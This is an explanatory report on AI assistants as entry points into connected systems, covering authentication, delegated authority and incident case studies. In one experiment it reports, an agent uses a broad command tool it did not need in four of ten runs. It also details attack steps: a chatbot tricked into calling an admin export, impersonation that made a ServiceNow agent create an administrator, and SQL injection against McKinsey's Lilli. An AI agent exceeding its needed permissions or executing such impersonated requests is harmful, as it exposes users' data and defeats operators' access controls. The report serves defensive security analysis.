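# Security of AI assistants as entry points into connected systems

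## How an AI assistant is connected to other systems

An AI assistant is software that uses a language model to answer people in conversation and may act through tools. Shops use assistants on their websites to deal with customers, and employers give them to staff to find documents or update sales records. To be of much use, an assistant needs access to the systems where the organisation keeps its information, such as the customer database, the mail server, the ticketing system and the identity service that handles logins. A connected system is any system that the assistant can read from or act on.

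These connections matter for security because the chat window is an entry point, a place where an outsider can first send a system input that has an effect. A stranger usually cannot query a company's order database directly, but can type a question into the company's chatbot, and software behind the chatbot may then query the database. The danger depends on what that software checks and records.

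The arrangement is common even on small sites. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, searched an archive of public web pages for traces of 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made add-ons that put a language model on a website. They found traces on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. In a spot check of 200 sites, only 125 had a chatbot that answered, but the count also leaves out the larger customer-service platforms, such as Zendesk.

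### One request from start to finish

When a customer of an online shop types "Where is my order?" into the chat window, the browser sends the text to an endpoint, a server address that accepts one kind of request, in this case chat messages. The server may belong to the shop, but for ten of the 17 plugins it belongs to the plugin's vendor, which passes the message on to the company that runs the model.

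Along with the text, the browser normally sends an identifier for the session, the state that ties a series of requests to one user and one conversation. The web server typically logs the time of the request and the network address it came from. The customer may already have logged in to the shop, which is a form of authentication, or establishing that a person or program is who it says it is. The chat does not automatically take over that login. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents*, a guide to the company's product for building assistants, explains how the assistant can identify a logged-in customer. On a Salesforce-hosted site open only to logged-in users, the assistant's tools can read the customer's account from the existing login session. A shop with its own website has to link the two sessions itself and securely pass an identifier, such as an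 email address, from one to the other. Without that link, the customer remains anonymous to the assistant even after logging in to the website.

The server next assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and might restrict the model to questions about the shop. The server then adds a description of each available tool, the conversation so far and the new message. It has to include the earlier conversation every time because the model keeps no memory between requests. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", and the interface of Anthropic, another model developer, works the same way by default. A program outside the model therefore has to store the history. Some of the plugins kept it on a server or with the model's provider, while eight left it in the visitor's browser, which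 sent it back with each new message.

Every message in this input has a role label (system, user, assistant or tool). Developers train models to give system messages more weight than user messages. That training influences what the model writes, but it does not establish who the customer is or which orders the customer may see.

The model then produces only text. To look up an order, it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the details the tool needs, such as an order number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding software reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the model's input, after which the model either writes an answer or requests another tool. A few tools, such as web search, can run on the model provider's servers, in which case the shop's software usually gets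 no notice of the call until it is over. Every other call goes through the shop's own code, which can refuse it before it reaches the database.

What belongs at this point is authorisation, deciding what an authenticated person or program may do. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* works through this very order lookup:

1. The customer receives a one-time password by email and enters it in the chat. The software stores the verified customer's ID in a variable that the user cannot set.
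2. When the model calls the order tool, the order number comes from the conversation, but the customer ID comes from the stored variable.
3. The tool looks for a customer record with that ID and returns an error if the ID is empty or matches nobody.
4. The tool fetches that customer's orders and returns the one with the requested number.

A visitor who types in somebody else's order number gets nothing, because the search covers only the visitor's own orders. If the developer had let the model fill in the customer ID, anyone who could get the model to write another customer's ID would see that customer's orders. OpenAI's *Function calling* similarly recommends that developers not ask the model for a value their program already has, though mainly to make tool calls more reliable.

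The order database runs its own check, which verifies the tool rather than the customer. The tool presents an access token, a digital credential that lets one program act on another system without a password. If the token is valid and covers the operation, the database returns the order. If the organisation has enabled audit logging, the database also adds an entry to its audit log, a record of who did what and when that is used to detect and investigate incidents.

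The result goes back into the model's input, the model turns it into a sentence, and the server sends the sentence to the customer's browser. Salesforce tells developers to treat generated text as untrusted and to encode it before display, so that the browser shows it as text instead of running it as code. The chat software may keep only a partial record of these steps. Most of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined showed site owners the visitor's messages and the chatbot's replies, but not the website content that the software had retrieved for the model. To trace how a single question was handled, an investigator may have to combine logs from the web server, the chat software, the tool and the database.

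### Whose authority the assistant uses

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes a tool-enabled assistant as having four parts: a language model, a set of tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the privileges available to them. Goel attributes the risk mainly to privileges that exceed what the task needs, when untrusted input can influence how the assistant uses them. The risk therefore depends heavily on the identity a tool call uses to access the connected system.

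One way to connect an assistant to another system is through permission delegated by the user. The user signs in to the system and agrees to let the assistant act for them, and the system's login service issues an access token on those terms. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets login standards, names OAuth 2.1 as the established standard for this. An assistant built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building assistants, can ask the user to sign in when a tool needs it, and can then do only what the user's account allows. The connected system enforces this limit with the same rules it applies to everyone. A fault in the assistant can still expose anything that user can open. *Agent identity*, documentation from the workplace assistant vendor Glean, warns that an agent may inherit the "entire access of an executive"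 for a task that needs only a fraction of it.

Delegation can also make the audit log unclear about who acted. In Glean's default arrangement, the log lists actions under the name of the person who triggered them. South objects that investigators then cannot distinguish what an employee did from what an assistant did on the employee's behalf, and recommends tokens that identify both the employee and the assistant.

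A shared service account belongs to the assistant rather than to a person, so every user's request reaches the connected system under the same name and with the same permissions. Salesforce runs customer-facing agents this way, whereas its employee-facing agents act as the employee who typed the prompt. A shop's customers generally have no accounts of their own in the order database, so they have few permissions to delegate to an agent. Because their requests all go through the same service account, the database cannot distinguish one customer's request from another's, and only the tool's code enforces the rule that customers see only their own orders. If a developer leaves that rule out, the assistant becomes a confused deputy, which is a program that can be induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Service accounts also have advantages. According to Glean,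 an administrator can limit what the agent can ever reach, the log can record the agent and the triggering user separately, and scheduled jobs do not stop when a person's token expires.

In the remaining option, an integration, the software that joins two systems, holds a fixed secret. The secret may be an API key, a string of characters that the connected system accepts as proof of permission, or the stored login of whoever built the integration. In Copilot Studio, an employee who builds an assistant can attach a tool with their own credentials, and everyone who uses the assistant then acts with the builder's permissions. Microsoft allows this by default, alongside user sign-in. Administrators can turn it off, which also rules out stored API keys, but assistants that run on a schedule then fail because nobody is there to sign in.

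A service account may log in with a fixed key, so the two arrangements overlap. But the account is an identity that administrators can limit and monitor, while a key on its own works for anyone who has copied it until someone revokes it. South favours short-lived credentials that the infrastructure renews automatically. Many older systems accept only a key. South describes a gateway for these systems that checks a token naming the user and the assistant, then exchanges it for the key. The gateway must record both names because the older system receives only the key.

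A system can also combine the agent's identity with the user's. Microsoft documents a design for business software in which the agent gets only the permissions that both it and the user hold. If the user may not read a certain type of record, the agent may not either, even if its own account could. This guards against both a broad service account and a highly privileged user. Goel notes that tying an assistant to its user's permissions requires more machinery for managing tokens and breaks workflows when the permissions are too narrow.

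### Three common deployments

Anyone with a browser can message a public customer chatbot. Salesforce's *Learn About Authentication for Topics and Actions* divides such an assistant's actions into public ones, such as giving opening hours, and private ones, such as updating personal details or requesting a refund, which require the assistant to verify the person first. Answering "Where is my order?" is a private action, although the question sounds as harmless as one about opening hours. The developer has to classify actions this way for every tool and every channel. If the same assistant also answers in a messaging app, there is no website login to carry over, so the developer must build some form of sign-in into the conversation.

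An assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents starts from a better position, because its users have normally logged in already. Software searches the documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. In its guide to employee-facing agents, Salesforce (2025) has the assistant run with the identity of the logged-in user. If an organisation instead gives the assistant broader access than its users have, they can use it to reach restricted material. Goel describes a developers' assistant with company-wide credentials, which an employee can ask to fetch code from a repository that the employee cannot access. The assistant also makes an employee's account more useful to an outsider who takes it over. An outsider without an account may still be able to get text into a document that the assistant will read. This is one route to prompt injection,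 input that makes a model follow instructions its developer did not intend. Group chats are also difficult because people with different permissions share one conversation, and South found no widely used protocol that supports an assistant serving them all.

Assistants that change records may serve the public or staff. Their distinguishing risk is that a mistake can cancel an order, issue a refund or send an email in a user's name. Salesforce requires developers to have the assistant ask for confirmation before such actions. This catches misunderstandings but does not verify identity, since an impostor can also click "Confirm". In Salesforce's training exercise *Test With and Without Authentication*, the learner has not yet configured an identity check. When the learner asks to cancel an order and clicks "Confirm", the assistant cancels it without establishing who is asking.

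Some of these assistants work with no person present. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes agents that run end to end without an active user from agents that act under a user's identity. An unattended assistant has nobody to sign in or confirm its actions, so it must rely on credentials that someone set up in advance and any limits placed on those credentials.

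Official guidance is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project for NIST, the US standards agency. The project would begin with agents inside enterprises, leave public-facing ones for later, and exclude systems that only retrieve documents for a model. They ask industry, among other things, how to tie an agent's action to the human who authorised it, and how to grant minimal permissions to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. NIST was still taking comments in November 2026. In a post drawing on comments it had received, NIST said that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades.

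## Delegated authority, and the argument that an assistant is a weaker way in

One of these decades-old problems is the confused deputy. Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, gave it that name after an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988) recounts the accident in *The Confused Deputy* about eleven years later and calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

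### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. It wrote them to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

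The obvious patches to the compiler do not work. Blocking debugging output to the compiler's own directory would stop people who might have good reason to send it there, and blocking the billing file by name would require changing the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy points out that the debugging code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The same thing can happen to a chatbot that starts out answering questions from public help pages and later gets access to the order database.

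Hardy traces the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer's and its own, with no way to indicate which one it meant to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a system command that let a program choose. The compiler would then write debugging output under the customer's authority, and an attempt to write to the billing file would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. Customers would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Hardy had a commercial interest in this solution as an employee of Key Logic, which had built an operating system on capabilities.

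If an online shop's order tool does not check who is asking, the order number corresponds to the file name and the service account to the compiler's permission. A token that carries the customer's own authority works much like the command Tymshare added, because the database can then refuse requests the customer is not authorized to make.

The comparison understates the difficulty because a language model composes the request itself. Hardy's compiler put the customer's text in one fixed place, the name of an output file, but a visitor's words can affect which tool a model calls and what values it supplies. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. David C argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a model has no built-in separation between instructions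 and data, so designers should assume that someone will sometimes mislead it and limit the damage. The worst case to plan for is an attacker with direct access to the assistant's tools.

### A support chatbot that wrote its own requests

*The Chatbot That Called Our Admin API*, by the software security testing firm AppSec Labs, describes something close to that worst case. The firm assessed a customer-support chatbot at a large, unnamed client. Users could ask about their own accounts, and the chatbot fetched the answers from the client's internal services. The model wrote complete web requests, including the addresses, instead of choosing from a fixed list of tools, and the server carried them out.

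The testers first asked for their own account details, and the model produced one ordinary request. They then asked for their details and the full list of users in the same message, and the model produced two requests. The second called a function meant for administrators that exports every user's record, and the testers received other people's data. They also gave the chatbot the address of an internal payments service, and the server tried to fetch data from it. AppSec Labs does not say whether any payment data came back.

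Either of two ordinary checks would have stopped the export. The server could have compared each request with a list of what a customer may do, or the export function could have required proof that an administrator was making the request. Both checks run in normal code and produce the same result however the message is worded. A system prompt instruction to avoid administrators' functions would not have provided the same protection, because it works only if the model follows it.

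The case is weak evidence. The post does not name the client, so outsiders cannot confirm the details, and AppSec Labs sells this kind of test. The post's closing scene, in which an attacker takes control of the client's whole cloud system, is hypothetical. The mechanism is believable, though, and matches Goel's scenario of a developers' assistant with company-wide credentials.

### The argument in four premises

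The general claim that assistants are a weak way into other systems rests on four premises:

1. People whom the connected system would refuse can reach the assistant.
2. The assistant has authority on the connected system.
3. The assistant's own checks are weaker than the connected system's.
4. The connected system accepts the assistant's requests without checking the person again.

If all four are true, someone who would be denied direct access to the connected system can read or change things there through the assistant. All four were true in the AppSec Labs case: any customer could use the chatbot, its server could call administrators' functions, nothing checked the model's output, and the internal services carried out the server's requests.

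The argument holds only if its premises are true of the same operation. A shop's chatbot may tell anyone the opening hours but require a one-time password before handling a refund. Strangers can reach it, and it has authority over refunds, but it does not follow that strangers can get refunds. An assistant is "weaker" in the relevant sense if it lets through at least one request that the connected system would have refused had the same person made it directly. An assistant with a modern login can therefore be weaker than an old order database if its tool never checks that the order belongs to the customer who is asking.

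The argument depends on every premise, so an organisation can block it by making any one of them false. The four ways to do this differ considerably in cost and in what they leave exposed.

The organisation can limit who reaches the assistant by putting it behind the same login as the connected system. Employee assistants usually have this protection already, but a public chatbot cannot, because it is meant to answer strangers. A login also does little to restrict people who are allowed to use the system but see only part of its data. AppSec Labs' testers seem to have been in that position, with an account of their own to ask about.

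The organisation can remove permissions that the assistant does not need. This is the most dependable repair, because an attacker cannot misuse a permission that the assistant lacks, but it also means the assistant can do less. Testers found several flaws in the public chatbot of the train operator Eurostar, for instance, but the chatbot had no authority over customer records. Unneeded permissions can also cause trouble without an attacker. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a tool for running any command on the machine, although its job needed only reading and writing files. The agent used the command tool in four of ten runs.

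Developers can make the assistant as strict as the system behind it by writing code that verifies who is asking and ties each request to that person. They have to do this for every tool and every channel, because a single gap can let an attacker in. In ServiceNow's software for handling staff requests, an outsider who knew a user's email address could act as that user through the assistant until the company fixed the flaw.

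The connected system can check the person again if the assistant presents a token issued on that person's behalf. Many organisations have not set their agents up this way. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a survey in which 43% of organisations have agents act through a shared or generic service account, and 31% let them act under a human user's identity. Organisations often use several arrangements at once, so the survey's shares add up to more than 100%.

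David C's preferred rule is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While reading email from strangers, an assistant would then have only the tools that a stranger may use. The rule comes from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, and David C likes its simplicity. It is harder to apply to an assistant that is useful because it combines a stranger's email with the company's own records.

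### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A large data theft in August 2025 seems at first to support the argument. Attackers stole access tokens held by Drift, a chat product from the sales software company Salesloft that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Drift uses these tokens to connect to a company's other systems, including the Salesforce database where many companies keep their customer records. The attackers used them to copy data from the Salesforce databases of a great many companies.

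Google's report on the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates them from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. It gives no number of victims. The usual figure comes from Google's team, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. The number that lost data may be lower, because the attackers did not necessarily steal from every organisation whose token they held.

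The attackers queried records of customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and exported large volumes of data. Larsen and colleagues judge that the attackers mainly wanted credentials, since they then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases often contain credentials because customers paste in logs and settings when they ask for help.

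One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, has published a detailed account. It used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch. According to Cloudflare (2025), the attackers logged in to its Salesforce database on 12 August with the stolen credential and listed the kinds of record it held. Over the next few days they counted records, studied how the support team worked and looked up the limits on automated requests. On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare learned of the intrusion from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, and its staff pieced the events together from other logs. They found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them and saw no sign of misuse.

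The attackers got the tokens by breaking into Salesloft. According to a 6 September notice in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, its investigators found that the attackers had access to the company's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the tokens for customers' connections. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account or why the tokens were in the cloud environment. The investigators' closing summary dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September and mentions the theft of code and stored secrets, but it does not explain the first break-in either.

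The damage also went beyond Salesforce. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, and Salesloft at first told customers without a Salesforce connection that the incident did not affect them. On 28 August Google's researchers reported that on 9 August the attackers had used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

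### Entry point or store of credentials

The attackers' earliest known entry point was the GitHub account, and they reached the victims' databases through Salesforce's API, using valid tokens that Drift had stored. They had no need to type anything into a Drift chat window, and nothing in the accounts from Google, Salesloft and Cloudflare suggests that they did. The thefts are therefore not evidence that people can get into connected systems by talking to an assistant.

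If breaking into Drift's servers counts as breaking in through the assistant because the servers are part of it, then any supplier that holds its customers' tokens is also an entry point, whether or not its product can hold a conversation. The next such theft suggests that Drift's ability to converse had little to do with the breach. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that attackers compromised Gainsight, another online business application, from late October 2025 and again used stolen tokens to get into Salesforce databases. Okta, which sells login and identity software, was a customer of both products.

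The difference matters for choosing a repair. Requiring a password from every visitor before the Drift chat began would not have reduced what the attackers got, and neither would stricter checks on what the chatbot may do for whom. Limiting the assistant's authority would have helped, as would making the connected system stricter about which of the assistant's requests it accepts. Cloudflare now recommends that companies give each outside product only the access it needs. A product that lets visitors contact a company probably doesn't need to be able to export every support case.

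Okta had limited the network addresses from which its Salesforce database would accept requests. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that attackers tried a stolen Drift token against that database and failed, and it names this restriction as the most important reason. Genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses, which Salesloft shared after the thefts so that customers could search their logs for traffic from other addresses. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop of a "short burst of attempts" from outside the permitted range. Many companies skip the restriction because someone has to set it up by hand, with help from every supplier involved.

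An address restriction checks which machine is sending a request but doesn't identify the person behind it. It stops a thief who replays a token from elsewhere. It would not have stopped the damaging requests in the AppSec Labs case, because they came from the chatbot's own server, as the internal services expected.

### Whether assistants usually have weaker checks

Some assistants do have weaker checks, as the argument assumes. Whether most do is an empirical question, and the surveys people cite on it mostly measure something else.

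The most frequently quoted figures are IBM's. Its annual report on the cost of data breaches (IBM, 2026) draws on a Ponemon Institute study, which IBM sponsored and analysed. The study covered 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. About one in five reported a breach aimed at an AI model or application. Of those, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), and only 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. IBM sells identity and encryption products, so it stands to gain from these findings.

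Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) describes the method behind the figures. By "proper AI access controls" IBM means measures such as role-based permissions and logins that require more than a password. The sample is not statistical, so a margin of error can't be calculated. The researchers think it leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, and all the answers about governance are self-reported. About 126 organisations (21%) had an AI-related breach, and the 92% refers only to them. A year earlier IBM (2025) reported 13% and 97%, but each year's study uses a different sample, so comparing the two does not show how any given company changed.

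Even taken at face value, the 92% figure can't be used to judge whether assistants are weaker than other systems, because IBM doesn't report how many of the same organisations lacked equivalent controls on their customer databases or mail. Those other systems may also have been poorly protected, since only 37% of the 602 organisations said that they encrypt sensitive data both in storage and in transit. The most common causes of the AI-related breaches were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. These causes look more like the Drift case than like someone fooling a chatbot, although IBM's categories cover AI models and applications of every kind and do not single out assistants.

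Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) comes closer to a comparison within one organisation. It reports a survey of 292 executives, conducted by the research firm Apprize360 in March 2026. Only 34% said that their organisation always applies the same security controls to AI agents and other automated systems as to its human staff. Okta concludes that nearly two-thirds of organisations apply weaker controls to agents. The answers do not support that conclusion, because an organisation that does not always apply the same controls may apply different ones, or even stricter ones in places. The question also compares agents with employees, whereas the premise compares an assistant with the system behind it. Okta, too, sells products for securing AI agents.

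Penetration tests, in which an organisation authorises someone to try to break in, provide evidence beyond opinion. Cobalt, which sells such tests, rated 32% of the findings in AI applications as high risk in its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), against 12% for all other kinds of system. Organisations had left about two-thirds of the high-risk AI findings unresolved, a larger share than for any other type of test. Because the risk ratings are reported as shares of findings, a system with three flaws, one of them serious, scores worse than a system with fifty flaws, six of them serious. Cobalt also does not match AI applications with other systems at the same organisation, and customers may submit their AI applications for testing when they are already worried about them.

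No study seems to have measured how often an assistant allows operations that the system's usual route refuses, though a small one could have been missed. Such a study would try a set of operations, like reading an order or changing an email address, through both routes at the same organisation and count how many succeeded only through the assistant.

How an assistant connects is a better guide than these surveys to whether the premise is true of it. The premise is most likely to be true when the assistant uses a shared account, because its developers then have to reproduce the connected system's rules themselves and may forget some.

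## Authentication: establishing who is asking

A tool that shows customers only their own orders can still reveal those orders to a stranger if the software is wrong about who is asking. Identification means stating who one is, for example by giving an email address or a customer number. Authentication proves that this claim is true, and authorisation determines what that person may do. An email address is useful for identification because many people know it, but this also means that giving the address does not prove it belongs to the person asking.

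A customer who types "This is Maria Jensen, please change my delivery address" has only given a name, but a language model can treat that name as proof of identity. Ordinary code therefore has to check who the customer is, as in Salesforce's order lookup.

### Three links that each need proof

Suppose an employee asks a company assistant on Slack how many days of holiday they have left. The platform that runs the assistant needs proof that the message comes from the company's Slack integration and not from another program on the internet. The integration usually proves this by sending a secret that only it and the platform should know.

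The platform must also establish which of its own accounts belongs to the person typing. Slack identifies the employee by a Slack account, which can't be matched to the holiday records until someone has linked the two. Finally, the assistant has to authenticate to the system that holds the records, typically with an access token or an API key.

Authenticating one link does not authenticate the others. A message can come from the genuine Slack integration and still name the wrong employee. If the records system does not require a token, an outsider who finds its address can query it without going through the assistant.

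### One secret for every ServiceNow customer

A flaw in ServiceNow's software for handling staff requests broke the first two links at once. The software's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, identifies what a person wants and runs a fixed script, which ServiceNow calls a topic. Staff can reach the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow.

In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider could become an administrator through this chatbot. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-12420. An attacker had to combine two authentication faults with a hidden route and an unusually powerful agent.

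The first fault was that ServiceNow's integrations for AI agents connected to the platform using the same fixed secret in every customer's copy of the software. Anyone who learned that secret could send messages to the chatbot of any customer with these integrations active.

The second fault was that the new integrations matched each sender to a ServiceNow account by email address alone. ServiceNow's software can require a second factor, such as a code from the user's phone, but these integrations did not use one. An outsider with the shared secret and an administrator's email address could therefore chat as that administrator.

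Even so, AppOmni judges that the two faults alone posed little risk. A topic can do only what its developer has scripted. The chatbot also sent its replies to a preset web address, so an impostor could not read them.

An impostor could, however, write to people. If the company offered human support, Costello could make the chatbot pass a message to a support worker by adding an undocumented setting to it. In a demonstration, support staff received a request, seemingly from an administrator, to create an account for a contractor. Any replies would have gone to the preset address, so an attacker could not have answered questions, but a hurried employee might still have created the account.

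### The agent that made the faults serious

Another ServiceNow interface lets outside AI agents give work to ServiceNow's own agents, and it requires a ServiceNow account. Costello read its code and saw that it rewrites each request as a chatbot message, places the message in the chatbot's queue and names a topic that runs AI agents. Customers could not open this topic in ServiceNow's design tool. But a message sent directly to the chatbot could name the same topic, and sending one did not require an account.

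According to AppOmni, any active agent would run if the account in use had the necessary permissions, even on a channel where the company had not deployed it. AppOmni said people generally believed that, apart from testing, an agent could run only on channels where a company had deployed it.

One such agent came with the software as an example. It had a tool that could create a record in any table, including those that hold user accounts and roles. The agent and the administrator role each had the same ID at every customer, so an attacker needed no inside knowledge of the company.

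Posing as an administrator, Costello told the agent in plain English to create a new user and give that user the administrator role. The second step required the new user's ID, which Costello could not see because the replies went elsewhere, but the agent had just created the user and could fill in the ID itself. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, so Costello waited about ten seconds and sent a message telling it to go ahead. Costello then reset the password through the ordinary "Forgot password?" link to get a working administrator login.

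The two faults let an impostor reach the assistant, but the impostor could do little there until the agent was added. The agent turned a one-way message into a series of changes to the database, and the impostor did not need to read any replies. The requests for confirmation gave no protection because the impostor answered them.

Requiring everyone to log in to ServiceNow through the company's central login service would have prevented the new administrator from signing in with a password. But AppOmni argues that an attacker could have got round this requirement by telling the agent to turn direct login back on, or to create an endpoint that needs no login.

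AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by changing the secret and removing the example agent. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow applied the fix to most of the copies it hosts and gave patches to customers who run their own. ServiceNow published its advisory on 12 January 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026). The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

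ServiceNow says it has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the repair, but an attack could have been hard to spot. Costello told TechInformed that investigators cannot tell from the conversation logs whether an impostor started a conversation. They would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address in the transaction logs or a new account with an outside email address.

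AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The official entry describes it in milder terms, as a flaw through which an outsider could impersonate another user and do whatever that user is allowed to do.

### McKinsey's Lilli

ServiceNow's integrations required only weak proof of identity, and some of the endpoints behind Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey, required none. More than 43,000 employees use Lilli to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research.

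CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the start-up, which sells automated security testing, used an AI agent with no login to test the platform, Lilli, on 28 February 2026. CodeWall had no contract with McKinsey. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the company regarded McKinsey's public policy on reporting flaws as permission to test.

The agent found the documentation for Lilli's API on the open internet. It described more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no authentication. One of those 22 saved users' searches in a database and was also vulnerable to SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to many databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker submits text that the database reads as part of a command instead of as data.

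Programmers normally prevent this by sending the data separately from the command, and Lilli's programmers had done so for the search text. But each message also contained field names, which label each piece of data, and the code pasted these names straight into the command. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the standard protection for data does not cover names. The database's error messages repeated the field names, and over fifteen attempts the agent used those messages to work out how the command was built. The database then began to return live data.

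CodeWall says that the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. According to Price, the model usage cost $20. CodeWall lists what it could reach:

- 46.5 million chat messages, stored as plain text
- 728,000 files
- 57,000 user accounts
- 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches

The agent also read individual employees' search histories through another flaw, a failure of authorisation in which the software returned a record without checking that it belonged to the person asking.

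The database also held 95 configurations for 12 types of model, including Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that shape its answers. An attacker with write access could have changed these prompts without changing Lilli's code. CodeWall describes this as a possibility and does not report changing any prompt.

CodeWall wrote to McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey closed the open endpoints, blocked public access to the documentation and took a development version offline. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it "within hours". An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information.

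The two accounts are compatible. An outsider may be able to reach millions of messages without reading them. In its statement, McKinsey did not mention staff accounts or system prompts, and it neither confirmed nor disputed CodeWall's figures.

D'Angelo, a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, notes that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs its agent used. The public record therefore supports the general course of the attack but does not independently prove each step or count. BeyondMachines' *Autonomous Agent Exploits SQL Injection in McKinsey AI Platform Lilli* reports that analysts also question whether the figures count records the agent retrieved or are only totals it inferred from information about the database.

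Authentication would have left the injection flaw in place but allowed only people with a Lilli account to exploit it. At a firm of this size, that is still a large group, but the firm can identify its members.

### AI vulnerabilities or ordinary web flaws

Security specialists disagree about what to call such cases. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, quoted in The Stack, says the Lilli flaw "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". The faults in both cases also occur in ordinary software: a password shared too widely, endpoints without a login, and an injection flaw. The official record of the ServiceNow flaw classes it as execution with unnecessary privileges, a category that can apply to any program.

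Neither attack required fooling a model, which is the best evidence for this view. ServiceNow's agent received an instruction that seemed to come from an administrator and carried it out, as it should have for a real administrator. A better-behaved model would probably have done the same, and a prompt-injection filter would have had little to detect, because the instruction was worded as an ordinary request. Most of the fixes were also conventional. D'Angelo accepts that AI affected how far the damage could spread in the Lilli case, but not how the attacker got in.

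The argument for calling them AI vulnerabilities is based on that damage. ServiceNow is the stronger example because faults that AppOmni considered minor gave an attacker full control once an agent could act on the messages. A conventional program that lets its user create any record in any table would be just as dangerous, but few companies would connect one to a chat channel. They do connect agents, because an agent that can do many things is more useful. Costello told TechInformed that the more powerful agents a company has built, the more an attacker can do.

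Rai thinks traditional security frameworks have no category for the kind of risk seen in the Lilli case, where changing the prompts could silently change how the assistant answered every employee. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* likewise presents the case as a breach of the "prompt layer", and the AI Incident Database includes it.

This part of the argument is weaker, because someone who can write to a news site's database can also change what its readers see. An altered prompt may be harder to notice than an altered article, since an assistant's answers vary anyway and there is no original to compare them with. But CodeWall did not demonstrate changing a prompt, while Costello actually created an administrator account.

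In both cases, the way in was an ordinary software flaw, and in ServiceNow's case the AI agent made it far more serious. Testing only how the model behaves would have missed the authentication faults in both systems. A team looking only for web flaws could have found ServiceNow's shared secret and email matching, but would have rated them as minor if it shared AppOmni's view of them.

### Tool servers that ask for no proof

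Many assistants reach connected systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools, such as one for searching a customer database. The assistant requests the list of tools from the server, then calls the ones it needs.

The first version of the protocol did not require authentication. Developers mostly ran its servers on their own computers, where the operating system kept other people out. Later versions specified how a server on the internet should use OAuth 2.1 to check who is calling, but a server can still run without authentication.

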